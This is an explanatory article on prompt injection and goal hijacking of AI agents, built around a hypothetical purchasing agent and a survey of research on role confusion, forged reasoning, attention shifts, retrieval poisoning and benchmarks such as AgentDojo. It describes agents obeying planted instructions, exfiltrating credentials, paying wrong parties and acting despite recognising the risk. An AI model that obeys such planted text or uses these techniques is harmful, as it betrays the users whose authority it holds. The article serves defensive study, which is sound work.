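# Context engineering as an attack surface: how manipulated context changes what an AI agent pursues

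## What an agent's context contains and who can write to it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or opening a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and chooses again, until the task is done. At each step, the model can draw only on its training and its context window, which is the text it can see when it produces its next output. The window holds a limited number of tokens, the small units in which models read and write text. Some of the text in the window comes from the company that built the agent, and some from the person using it. Much of the rest comes from outsiders, such as people who send emails, run websites or publish add-on tools.

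Anyone who can get text into the context window can attempt goal manipulation, which means making the agent pursue an end, or a version of its task, that its user did not intend. The method researchers have studied most is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who cannot edit the user's or the developer's prompt plants text in something the agent will read later. Practitioners take goal manipulation seriously. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that "Agent Goal Hijack" is the first entry on the list from OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks.

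Consider a purchasing agent that can read its user's email, search company documents, keep a memory and make payments. The user says: "Compare the three supplier quotes in my inbox and pay a €2,000 deposit to the cheapest. Ask me before paying anything larger."

The request leaves the main decisions open. The user has not named the cheapest supplier or given a bank account for the deposit, so the agent has to find both in the emails. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injected text, points out that many requests are like this. The agent can decide which bill to pay or which message to send only from text it gathers while working. An agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote would be safe from them, but it could not do the job.

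### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. Before the user types anything, the context holds only the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The software adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, which acts on the outside world. The software then adds the tool's response to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model.

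The purchasing agent would probably first search the mailbox for quotes. Three emails come back, so its context window now holds text written by three suppliers alongside the user's instructions. The agent might open an attachment, look up a supplier in the company's documents and write itself a note of the three prices. Finally, it calls the payment tool with a payee, an amount and an account number it took from an email.

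Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, put the cycle into two lines of notation:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

At round i, the model M selects tool calls Tᵢ based on the context Cᵢ and the available tools 𝒯. The next context is the old one plus whatever those calls returned from the environment E. Because each context contains the one before it, a sentence that enters at round two is still there at round ten and can influence every choice in between.

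*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection. Most of the attacks in the survey target reasoning and action selection, where the agent uses the text it has gathered to decide what to do.

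### What developers put in the window

The basic loop only ever adds text, and real agents cannot work that way for long. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the reason. A language model of the current type relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and its recall of what the window contains gets worse as the window fills. Developers therefore have to choose what goes in at each step. Anthropic calls this work context engineering and defines it as "the set of strategies for curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while the model runs, including whatever lands in the window besides the prompt. Its main operations are these:

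- Retrieval brings documents into the window, either before the model starts or when the agent follows a file path, query or link.
- Note-taking has the agent write to memory, meaning text that it stores outside the window and loads again later.
- Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, so that the agent can continue in a fresh window.
- Sub-agents handle parts of the task in windows of their own and return a condensed report, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

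The context pipeline is the software that selects, formats, stores, shortens and delivers all this text. It is meant to keep the agent competent over long tasks, and Anthropic's guide evaluates pipeline techniques by that standard. These techniques also move text around, often rewording it. After one round of note-taking, a claim from a supplier's email can appear in the context window as the agent's own note.

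### Who can write to each part

Li and colleagues examined how twelve widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, assemble their contexts. Beyond prompts and tool results, some agents loaded sources such as the names of files and folders in the working directory, or the messages programmers had attached to recent code changes. The researchers describe each source by its content, role and scope. The role is a label that marks who a stretch of context comes from. OpenAI's models distinguish five roles, ranked from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Anthropic's and Google's use four. This intended ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and tool outputs are meant to carry no authority in it. The scope is whether a source applies to everything the user does on that machine, to one project, or to a single session.

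*ContextLeak* (2026), a study of malicious tools that steal an agent's context, classifies context more simply, by how long it lasts. The user's prompt, the conversation and the record of the agent's steps belong to the current task, while memory, the knowledge base and the list of installed tools persist across tasks. The table combines the two classifications for the main parts of a context.

| Part of the context | Developer | User | Third party | The agent itself | How long the text stays |
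|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes it | Can adjust it in some products | Only by supplying a ready-made sub-agent | No direct route | Returns in every session |
| Tool and skill descriptions | Writes those of built-in tools | Chooses what to install | Writes those of the tools and skills it publishes | Can add some, where it finds and loads skills on its own | As long as the tool or skill stays installed |
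| User request | No | Writes it | Only through text that the user pastes in | No | The current session |
| Retrieved documents | Sometimes supplies a collection | Supplies own files | Writes web pages, shared files and the like | Can write files that it later retrieves | The current session, but the document can come back |
| Tool outputs | Sets the format | Supplies some of the data | Writes emails, comments and pages that the tools return | Affects them through its choice of calls | The current session, unless the pipeline clears or saves them |
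| Memory | Sets the format and loading rules | Writes or edits it | Reaches it through the agent, or through files the user copies | Writes it | Across sessions, until someone removes it |
| History | No | Writes own messages | Present through the tool outputs it records | Writes its own earlier steps | Until compaction or the end of the session; longer if the software saves it |

Third parties can influence the content in every row, though their access to the system prompt and the user's request is limited. Of the long-lived rows, outsiders can most readily reach tool descriptions and memory, which users seldom reread. *ContextLeak*'s division matters because hostile text in an email is a problem for one task, but if the same text is stored in memory, it is a problem for every task that loads it.

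*Bad Memory* (2026) tests what agents do when a memory file already contains hostile text. It starts from the observation that agents trust instructions in memory files as if the user had written them. This trust is reasonable while the user, or an agent the user controls, is the only author, but not once someone copies in a configuration from an online forum.

Even a single tool output can have more than one author. In the simplified email record that Choi and colleagues use, the mail service fills in the message number and the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. All four fields arrive in one block, separated by punctuation. The purchasing agent has to rely on the sender field to know which supplier a quote comes from, but the text next to that field comes from someone who may want to mislead the agent.

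Researchers who formalise these attacks usually sort context by origin. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, divides it into system and developer text, user text, the agent's own text and observations from the environment, which include emails, web pages and group-chat messages. The origin of a piece of text is clear when it enters the context but less clear afterwards. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) allows for this by letting one input have more than one source, as the purchasing agent's note of three prices would. Li and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this ambiguity. They used an automated analysis of the twelve agents and found 282 context sources through which an attacker's text could end up with a higher role, or a wider scope, than it started with. They also built working demonstrations against all twelve, which shows that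 the routes exist but not how often anyone uses them.

### The goal is text in the same window

The user's goal has no protected place in the context. "Pay a €2,000 deposit to the cheapest" is a few tokens among thousands, and it reaches the model through the same channel as the suppliers' emails. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, describes the input as a single flattened sequence with no structural division between instructions and data, in which the model cannot reliably tell where a passage came from. Role labels help, but how much depends on how the model was trained to treat them.

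*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and notes that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user whose machine it is on. Approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow that authority from outside, but the agent itself has no lower privilege level for actions that a stranger's text prompted. In the purchasing case, only the model's reading of "Ask me before paying anything larger" prevents a larger payment, unless a developer has also written a limit into the payment tool.

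In September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples of this weakness, Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard the directions and produce a taunt instead, which GPT-3 did. Willison saw that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's input into one string, much as careless programmers had once built database queries. Building queries that way had led to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a language-model equivalent, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

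Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured the effect on 35 application prompts taken from OpenAI's examples page. In one attack, which they called goal hijacking, the attacker's input makes the model abandon its assigned task and print a string the attacker chose. Simple handwritten inputs achieved this in up to 58.6% of attempts with the standard hostile string. The tests used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, so the figure does not apply to today's systems. It is still of interest that the most capable version they tested was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked in 13.8% of attempts.

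In both cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead placed hostile text where a model would read it while serving someone else, an attack they named indirect prompt injection. In one test, they hid the text in the source of a web page that Microsoft's Bing Chat was reading for a user, and Bing Chat tried to coax the user into revealing their name. In others, they put it in emails processed by a mock assistant running on GPT-4, and the assistant forwarded the hostile email to its user's contacts. These were demonstrations, several on mock applications with prepared content, and the paper gives no success rates. They showed that an attacker without access to the conversation can still manipulate a model by planting text in something it will read.

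Computer security faced a similar problem much earlier. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user did not, so the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using for which purpose. He favoured a design in which the reference to a file and the permission to use it are the same object, so that a user could never direct the compiler to a file the user had no right to open.

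Like the compiler, the purchasing agent holds its user's authority, in this case to pay, and a supplier can influence the name of the payee. The comparison became official advice in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argued that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy because it has a boundary to enforce, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He concluded that designers should expect some injections to succeed and limit what a confused agent can do. His judgement concerns models as they now work, and he says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

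### What can happen to the goal

An agent can stop serving its user in several ways, which need different remedies. The four categories below are a working classification for this discussion, not an established taxonomy.

**The goal is replaced.** An instruction planted in a supplier's email makes the agent stop comparing quotes and forward the user's confidential correspondence to an outside address. Goal hijacking, in Perez and Ribeiro's sense, falls into this category. The user will probably notice, because the agent doesn't deliver the comparison they asked for.

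**An attacker adds a sub-goal.** The agent compares the quotes, pays the right deposit and also sends the two losing quotes to the winner. Greshake and colleagues call this a "malicious side task". The added sub-goal is harder to notice because the user gets everything they requested. A test that counted only completed tasks would record a success.

**The agent keeps its goal but pursues it on false premises.** An attacker writes one email so that the model reads part of it as a separate message from another supplier, with a lower price and a different account number. The agent does exactly what the user said and pays the wrong party. Choi and colleagues call this data injection, in which the model accepts planted text as trustworthy data, and distinguish it from instruction injection, in which the model treats planted text as an order. Because no step departs from the user's request, a monitor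 that looks for such departures won't detect the attack.

**The goal is lost.** After a long correspondence, the pipeline compacts the history, and the summary leaves out the instruction "Ask me before paying anything larger". A supplier then sends an invoice for €6,000, and the agent pays it without asking. *Ring-0 by Default* cites earlier work in which compaction removed standing constraints. This can happen without an attacker, and a search for planted text would find nothing.

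These categories overlap. Greshake and colleagues also used planted instructions to make Bing Chat summarise its search results wrongly. The model followed an outsider's instructions, as in a replacement, but it still produced the summary the user had asked for, and that summary left the user with false beliefs. The mechanism and the outcome have to be judged separately, because injected instructions can distort a task as well as replace it, and a constraint can be lost by accident or because an attacker arranged it.

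## Why models follow text that has no authority

When a supplier's email reaches the purchasing agent, the software labels it as a tool output. The label means that the agent may use the prices in the email but should not follow instructions in it. Agents sometimes follow such instructions anyway, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that models identify the speaker mainly by how a text sounds, so they treat an email phrased like a user's request as having a user's authority. Other explanations focus on where the model's attention goes or on habits it learned in training.

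### The intended order

Early language models had no roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that a model asked "What is 1+1?" might reply with another question, because it had only learned to continue text. Users worked around this by writing out a dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" where the answer should begin. Developers later replaced these labels with role tags, special markers that the software puts around each stretch of text and that users no longer control.

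The tags then took on a second job, which was to convey the instruction hierarchy that OpenAI trains its models to follow. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states a similar scheme formally. The paper pairs each message m with a privilege level ℓ(m) and orders the levels:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

It adds that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the context. The same email can be plain information in one context and imply an action that the system prompt forbids in another. A model therefore has to work out who sent a message and whether it is an instruction.

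A message's role tag doesn't always match the source of the text inside it. Anthropic's interface, for example, delivers tool results inside user messages. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of how agent software can raise the privilege of a piece of text, still classifies these results as tool-level content because they arrive in their own structured block. The model also has to learn to distinguish that block from the user's own text.

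Conventional software doesn't depend on learning of this kind. An operating system decides whether a program may open a file by running a check that the program cannot influence. A language model has no equivalent check. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers. Training makes the model more likely to respond as the tags require, but how much more likely depends on the model.

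Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested whether eight models favor requirements in the system prompt over those in the user's message. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. They put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then compared the results with a control in which both were in the user's message. Moving a requirement into the system prompt raised compliance with it in three models, lowered it in three, and made almost no difference in two. Compliance rose by 45 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B but fell by 29 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. The tasks were not too hard for the models, since all eight met the requirements at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted.

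This agrees with earlier behavioural work. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that separating system and user prompts does not produce a reliable hierarchy, even for simple formatting conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) illustrates their method with an example in which the system prompt specifies at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Ye and colleagues cite *Control Illusion* and Zhang and colleagues' IHEval benchmark (2025) as evidence that swapping instructions between roles often leaves a model's output unchanged.

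These experiments tested conflicts between system prompts and user messages, mostly over harmless formatting requirements. They do not measure how often an agent obeys instructions in an email. They also do not show why a model follows the lower-ranked instruction. It might misjudge which text came from whom, or it might represent the source correctly and ignore the ranking. Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish these two causes.

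### Role probes

Ye and colleagues used probes to examine models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these states. A linear probe just multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so it can detect a property only if the hidden state encodes it fairly simply.

Ordinary transcripts make poor training material for such a probe. Text in user tags nearly always reads like a user's text, so a classifier could learn to detect the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and chain of thought (the model's working notes). They used about 1,250 sequences per model, added filler text to even out positions, and excluded the hidden states of the tags. The only systematic difference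 left between roles was the tag's effect on the text inside it.

For each token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers define

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

and define Toolness and "CoTness" (for chain of thought) in the same way. They describe these as measures of the role the model perceives. Put more strictly, high Userness means that a token's hidden state resembles that of neutral text inside user tags.

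The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, run on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's words and the final answers stayed at 5% or below. This showed that the probes worked on real dialogue, which they had not been trained on. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning's CoTness fell only to 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

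A repeat of the test ran four models on 200 real conversations, this time with the users' words inside tool tags. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains text that reads like a request from its user. If the tags determined which role the models perceived, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would approach 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
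|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect in every model, but style had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that untrusted text that imitates a role takes on that role's authority.

### From confusion to obedience

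Role confusion matters for security only if models also obey the text whose source they mistake. To test whether they do, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different frames. Some frames labelled the text as the user's, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no hint about its source.

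Across 1,000 attempts, the researchers measured Userness over the words of the command alone. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and success rose almost steadily in between. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Merely claiming that the command came from the user moved the hidden states towards the region that genuine user tags produce.

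Such frames might be better attacks for some unrelated reason, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each frame declared. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). On that estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness increases the odds of success by about 80%.

In a second set of experiments, Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning, which is text written to resemble the model's own chain of thought. They tested it on six OpenAI models whose failure rates on a standard benchmark of harmful requests were 0% to 4%. Forged reasoning raised the average failure rate to about 60%, though the three GPT-5 models failed less often, at 17% to 52%. It also worked on agents when it was placed in a web page. A planted command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it reached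 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as those that gave plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their arguments, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness on gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%. This makes it unlikely that the models followed the forgeries because they weighed the reasons and found them convincing.

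The percentages should not be applied to current systems, because the six models date from 2025 and Ye and colleagues expected later safety training to teach models to recognise this kind of forgery. But the researchers argue that learning to spot one imitation does not teach a model to tell its own reasoning from someone else's.

### Is the confusion a cause?

The rewriting experiment shows that style causally affects success, but not that it does so by changing the model's representation of roles. Rewriting a passage changes many of its properties at once, and any of them could affect both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour. Holding the command fixed and controlling for the declared role rules out some alternatives, but Userness could still be a marker of something else that makes the agent comply.

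A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Its results can also differ from what the model says about where a text came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) compared role probes with the answers models gave when a user quoted part of a tool output and asked, "Did I send this to you?" In one condition, which added a prefix to the text planted in the tool output, Gemma 4 31B never attributed any of that text to a source other than the tool, but the probe flagged part of the output as belonging to another role every time.

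A more direct test is to change the model's hidden states, but not the text, and see whether its behaviour changes. Russinovich (2026) did this in *CounterSteer*, a defence developed at Microsoft, by adding or subtracting a fixed vector as the model read tool results. He found that the role signal was causally linked to following injections in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Ye and colleagues' probes had found strong role confusion in both models, but they ran their 1,000-attempt test only on gpt-oss-20b, where Russinovich found the causal link.

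Russinovich found a direction in the hidden states that influenced obedience in both models. He derived it by comparing episodes in which the model followed a planted instruction with episodes in which it resisted, without using role tags. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a direction derived this way raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Something in the hidden states over the planted text therefore helps determine whether the model obeys, but a role probe does not always measure it.

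Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between the layers of a single model. They trained probes to identify a command's role, either an instruction to carry out or part of a text to summarise. The probes remained accurate when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so they were not just detecting the marks. The researchers then took 100 pairs of requests that called for different tools and transferred the component of the hidden state along the role direction from one request to the other. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16. At layers 18 to 22 it changed 82% to 98% of choices, whereas transferring everything except that component changed 4% to 7%.

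This is evidence that the direction can control behaviour, but only late in the computation. It also does not directly test role confusion, because the paired requests differed in which tool they needed, not in who sent them. On realistic attacks, Yu and colleagues obtained their effects with directions estimated from runs where the attack hijacked the model and runs where the model resisted, as Russinovich had.

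Balp-Straffon and colleagues give another reason not to treat an accurate probe as an explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, they predicted from the hidden states which side of a conflict the model would follow, with up to 97% accuracy. But when they used the direction that best separated the outcomes to change the model's behavior, compliance with the system prompt rose only from 13% to 16%. An average of four less accurate directions raised it to 53%.

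There is good evidence that role confusion predicts attack success on gpt-oss-20b, and some evidence that it contributes to that success. It remains unproven as a general explanation of prompt injection, which is how Ye and colleagues present it. The four models they probed all have between about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and only the developers of closed models can run such probes on them.

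### Attention and shortcuts

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) locates the failure in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some earlier tokens more than others as it computes the next one. Just before the model answers, certain attention heads (the units that do this weighting) normally concentrate on the instruction it should follow. During a successful attack, they shift towards the planted instruction. The researchers call this shift the distraction effect and use it to detect attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) extends the method to agents and reports that the original evaluation used single-turn data sets.

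Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, compared attention and role measures on the same attacks in two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They evaluated each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is chance). For successful attacks, the attention measure had an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, and the role measure had 0.822 and 0.802. Both measures had lower AUROCs for failed attacks, so they track whether an attack works as well as whether one is present.

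Attention did better, but the comparison is not quite fair to Ye and colleagues. Gupta and Tembey measured how closely planted text resembled system text, whereas the original agent experiment measured its resemblance to user text. They also used only one prompt format and replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had succeeded. A deeper problem is that attention is closer to the outcome than resemblance is. A model must draw on a planted instruction somehow to carry it out, so a shift in attention may describe the hijacking without explaining what caused it.

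Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, look to training for an explanation. Developers often teach models to resist injection with examples in which the hostile text always appears in the low-privilege role. A model can do well on these examples by learning what attacks look like, without learning anything about roles. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such examples and gave it a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. It refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt, where it had authority. The original model had refused 100% and 74% of the time, so fine-tuning had made the model more cautious and less sensitive to roles.

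Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it had no attack patterns to memorise, but it learned other shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs stayed largely the same, because the model had learned to perform certain types of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one family of attacks from 33% to 96%. But the model still gave special weight to whatever came nearest the beginning of the text. Placing a few bland sentences before the key instruction cut the model's success on one test from 100% to below half. Shifting only the numbers that encode the instruction's position gradually produced the same effect.

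Ye and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text near the start of a sequence scored close to 100% on their measure of resemblance to system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This connects the two accounts, since a shortcut learned in training could produce the confusion that probes measure. But Wang and colleagues studied small models with two roles and no tools, so their experiments show that such shortcuts can arise but don't show which ones current agents have.

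### What each account predicts

According to all these explanations, a role tag is one cue among several, and an attacker can supply some of the others. The explanations differ on what happens next, and therefore on what would make an attack succeed. Suppose a supplier's email includes an instruction for the purchasing agent to forward the competing quotes.

If role confusion is the main problem, the email should work better the more it reads like the user's own request, even when the action it asks for stays the same. If the main problem is attention, the email could also work without imitating the user, for example if a separator drew the model's focus to the instruction by setting it apart from the surrounding text. If the model relies on shortcuts learned in training, it should fail wherever a situation departs from the regularities of its training data. Those failures should differ between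 models trained on different data, and training on new examples should fix each failure without preventing the next.

A model may also recognise the danger and act regardless. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 turns in which a planted instruction was present and a probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Similarly, in one of Ye and colleagues' transcripts, the agent noted that uploading secrets was forbidden before the forged reasoning led it to upload them. These cases do not refute role confusion, because a model can recognise that a request is suspicious while still representing its source incorrectly. They do suggest that better perception of roles would not prevent every failure.

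None of these accounts covers data injection, where the email contains no instruction that the model could refuse. Russinovich found a related limit when attackers tried to change a value inside an otherwise legitimate tool call. His probes could detect the model's decision only as the model wrote the value into the call, not from the planted text.

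## Instructions planted in retrieved documents and tool outputs

A hostile instruction in a supplier's email is harmless until an agent reads it, obeys it and has a tool that can carry it out. Suppose one of the three suppliers wants the purchasing agent to forward the two rival quotes to him, and he hides a sentence telling it to do so in his own email. He can easily send the email, but the agent's mailbox search then has to select it. The context pipeline inserts the message into the context window, perhaps after shortening it, which could remove the planted sentence. The model then has to treat the sentence as an instruction and produce a tool call that the software will carry out, with the right messages attached and the right address filled in.

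The tools in this story are honest. The attacker controls only some of the text they return.

### The odds of a single attempt

Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of the whole attack is a product of conditional probabilities. Let R be the event that the planted text reaches the context window, which covers sending, selection and insertion. Let O be the event that the model obeys it, and T the event that the software carries out the resulting tool call. Then

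P(success) = P(R) × P(O | R) × P(T | R, O)

Suppose the mailbox search returns the supplier's email 40% of the time, and the model obeys the planted sentence 5% of the times it reads it. In half of those cases, the agent sends the quotes to the supplier. In the rest, it gets the address wrong or stops to ask the user. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

Halving any of the three factors halves the risk. If the email tool cannot send to outside addresses, the last factor is zero, and it no longer matters how readily the model follows planted instructions.

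One percent sounds small, but an attacker who can send one email can send a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A hundred copies of one email, all sent to the same agent, may amount to little more than a single attempt. Suppose one agent in a hundred always falls for a certain wording and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but sending the email a hundred times to one agent leaves the chance at 1%. Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and improve the wording. And a user who notices the third email may block the sender, which ends the series.

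If every attempt has a 1% chance, a hundred attempts produce one success on average, whether or not they are independent. The chance of at least one success depends on how the attempts are related and can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

### Getting a document retrieved

The attacker's message competes with few others for retrieval in a small mailbox, but in a large document collection or on the web it may compete with millions, and the attacker has to get it selected over them.

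Document search for language models commonly relies on embeddings. A model converts the query q and each document d into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes a similarity score s(q, d) for every document and puts the k highest-scoring ones into the context window. A poisoned document p therefore has to meet two conditions:

1. Its score s(q, p) is among the k highest for the query.
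2. Once it is in the context with the other k − 1 documents, it sways the model towards the answer or action that the attacker wants.

The 2024 paper PoisonedRAG framed the problem this way for systems that answer questions from a document collection. The first condition corresponds to P(R) in the formula above and the second to P(O | R).

The conditions are hard to meet with a single passage. Text that repeats the likely query will rank well but change nothing, while a command to forward emails will rank poorly because it doesn't resemble any question about suppliers. An attacker can solve this by writing the document in two parts, one to match the query and one to influence the model. The first part doesn't need the user's exact words, because the search compares meanings, but the attacker must still guess roughly what people will ask.

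A planted document is also more likely to be retrieved when fewer relevant pages compete with it. If hundreds of good pages discuss a popular product, the k-th best score is high, and the planted document must beat it. For an obscure part number, there may be no relevant page, and almost anything that mentions the number will be retrieved. An attacker can also publish several differently worded documents to fill more than one of the k places, which leaves less room for text that contradicts them.

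The second condition is easier to meet when the planted step seems to belong to the task. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that their strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an unwanted tool call look necessary to the user's task. For example, the purchasing agent might ignore a bare order to forward the quotes to an outside address but follow an instruction to "verify" them with that address.

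Many tools don't rank their results. A tool that returns every unread message or every open support ticket delivers the planted text whenever the agent calls it, so P(R) is close to 1 and the attack depends on the last two factors.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Most benchmarks measure those last two factors. The best-known is *AgentDojo* (2024), which consists of 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task with an injected goal the attacker wants the agent to pursue. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's user tasks are spread over four simulated environments, with 16 in banking, 20 in travel, 21 in the messaging service Slack and 40 in an office workspace.

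In the tests described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a user task might be to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the injected goal is to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The hostile text goes in marked places where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program, rather than a language model, checks the state of the environment to see whether, for example, money has moved or an email has gone out. The paper counts over 900 combinations of user tasks and injected goals, more than the original 629, so success rates from different studies may not cover the same cases.

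Researchers report two measures. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the injected goal. Both measures are needed to interpret a result. An agent can also finish the user's task while pursuing an injected sub-goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest built on AgentDojo in which a human attacker's attempt counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the injected one.

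Attack success rates on AgentDojo depend heavily on how the attacker words the instruction, so testing only a few wordings can make an agent look safer than it is. Ying and colleagues tried seven wordings on an undefended agent. Six succeeded in 2% to 4% of cases. The seventh, which presents the instruction as an important message, succeeded in 45% and reduced the agent's utility from 85% without an attack to 58%.

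The same caution applies to recent models with scores near zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, reports attack success rates of 0.0% for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a variant of AgentDojo. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attacker, which revised its text after each failure, got both models to make an unwanted tool call in 99 of 100 scenarios. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, which look less suspicious, and allowed up to 320 tries per scenario. Even so, a score of zero against fixed text does not mean that a model ignores instructions in tool outputs.

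### Public red-teaming competitions

Fixed sets of attacks become outdated, so researchers also pay people to invent new ones in public red-teaming competitions, where participants attack AI systems with the organisers' permission. NIST, the US standards agency, regards these competitions as a way to assess how secure current systems are against attack.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an early contest in which teams attacked an email assistant running on either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. The contest had 621 registrations and a $10,000 prize pool. Each level combined a scenario, a model and a defence, and the hardest levels used all the defences at once.

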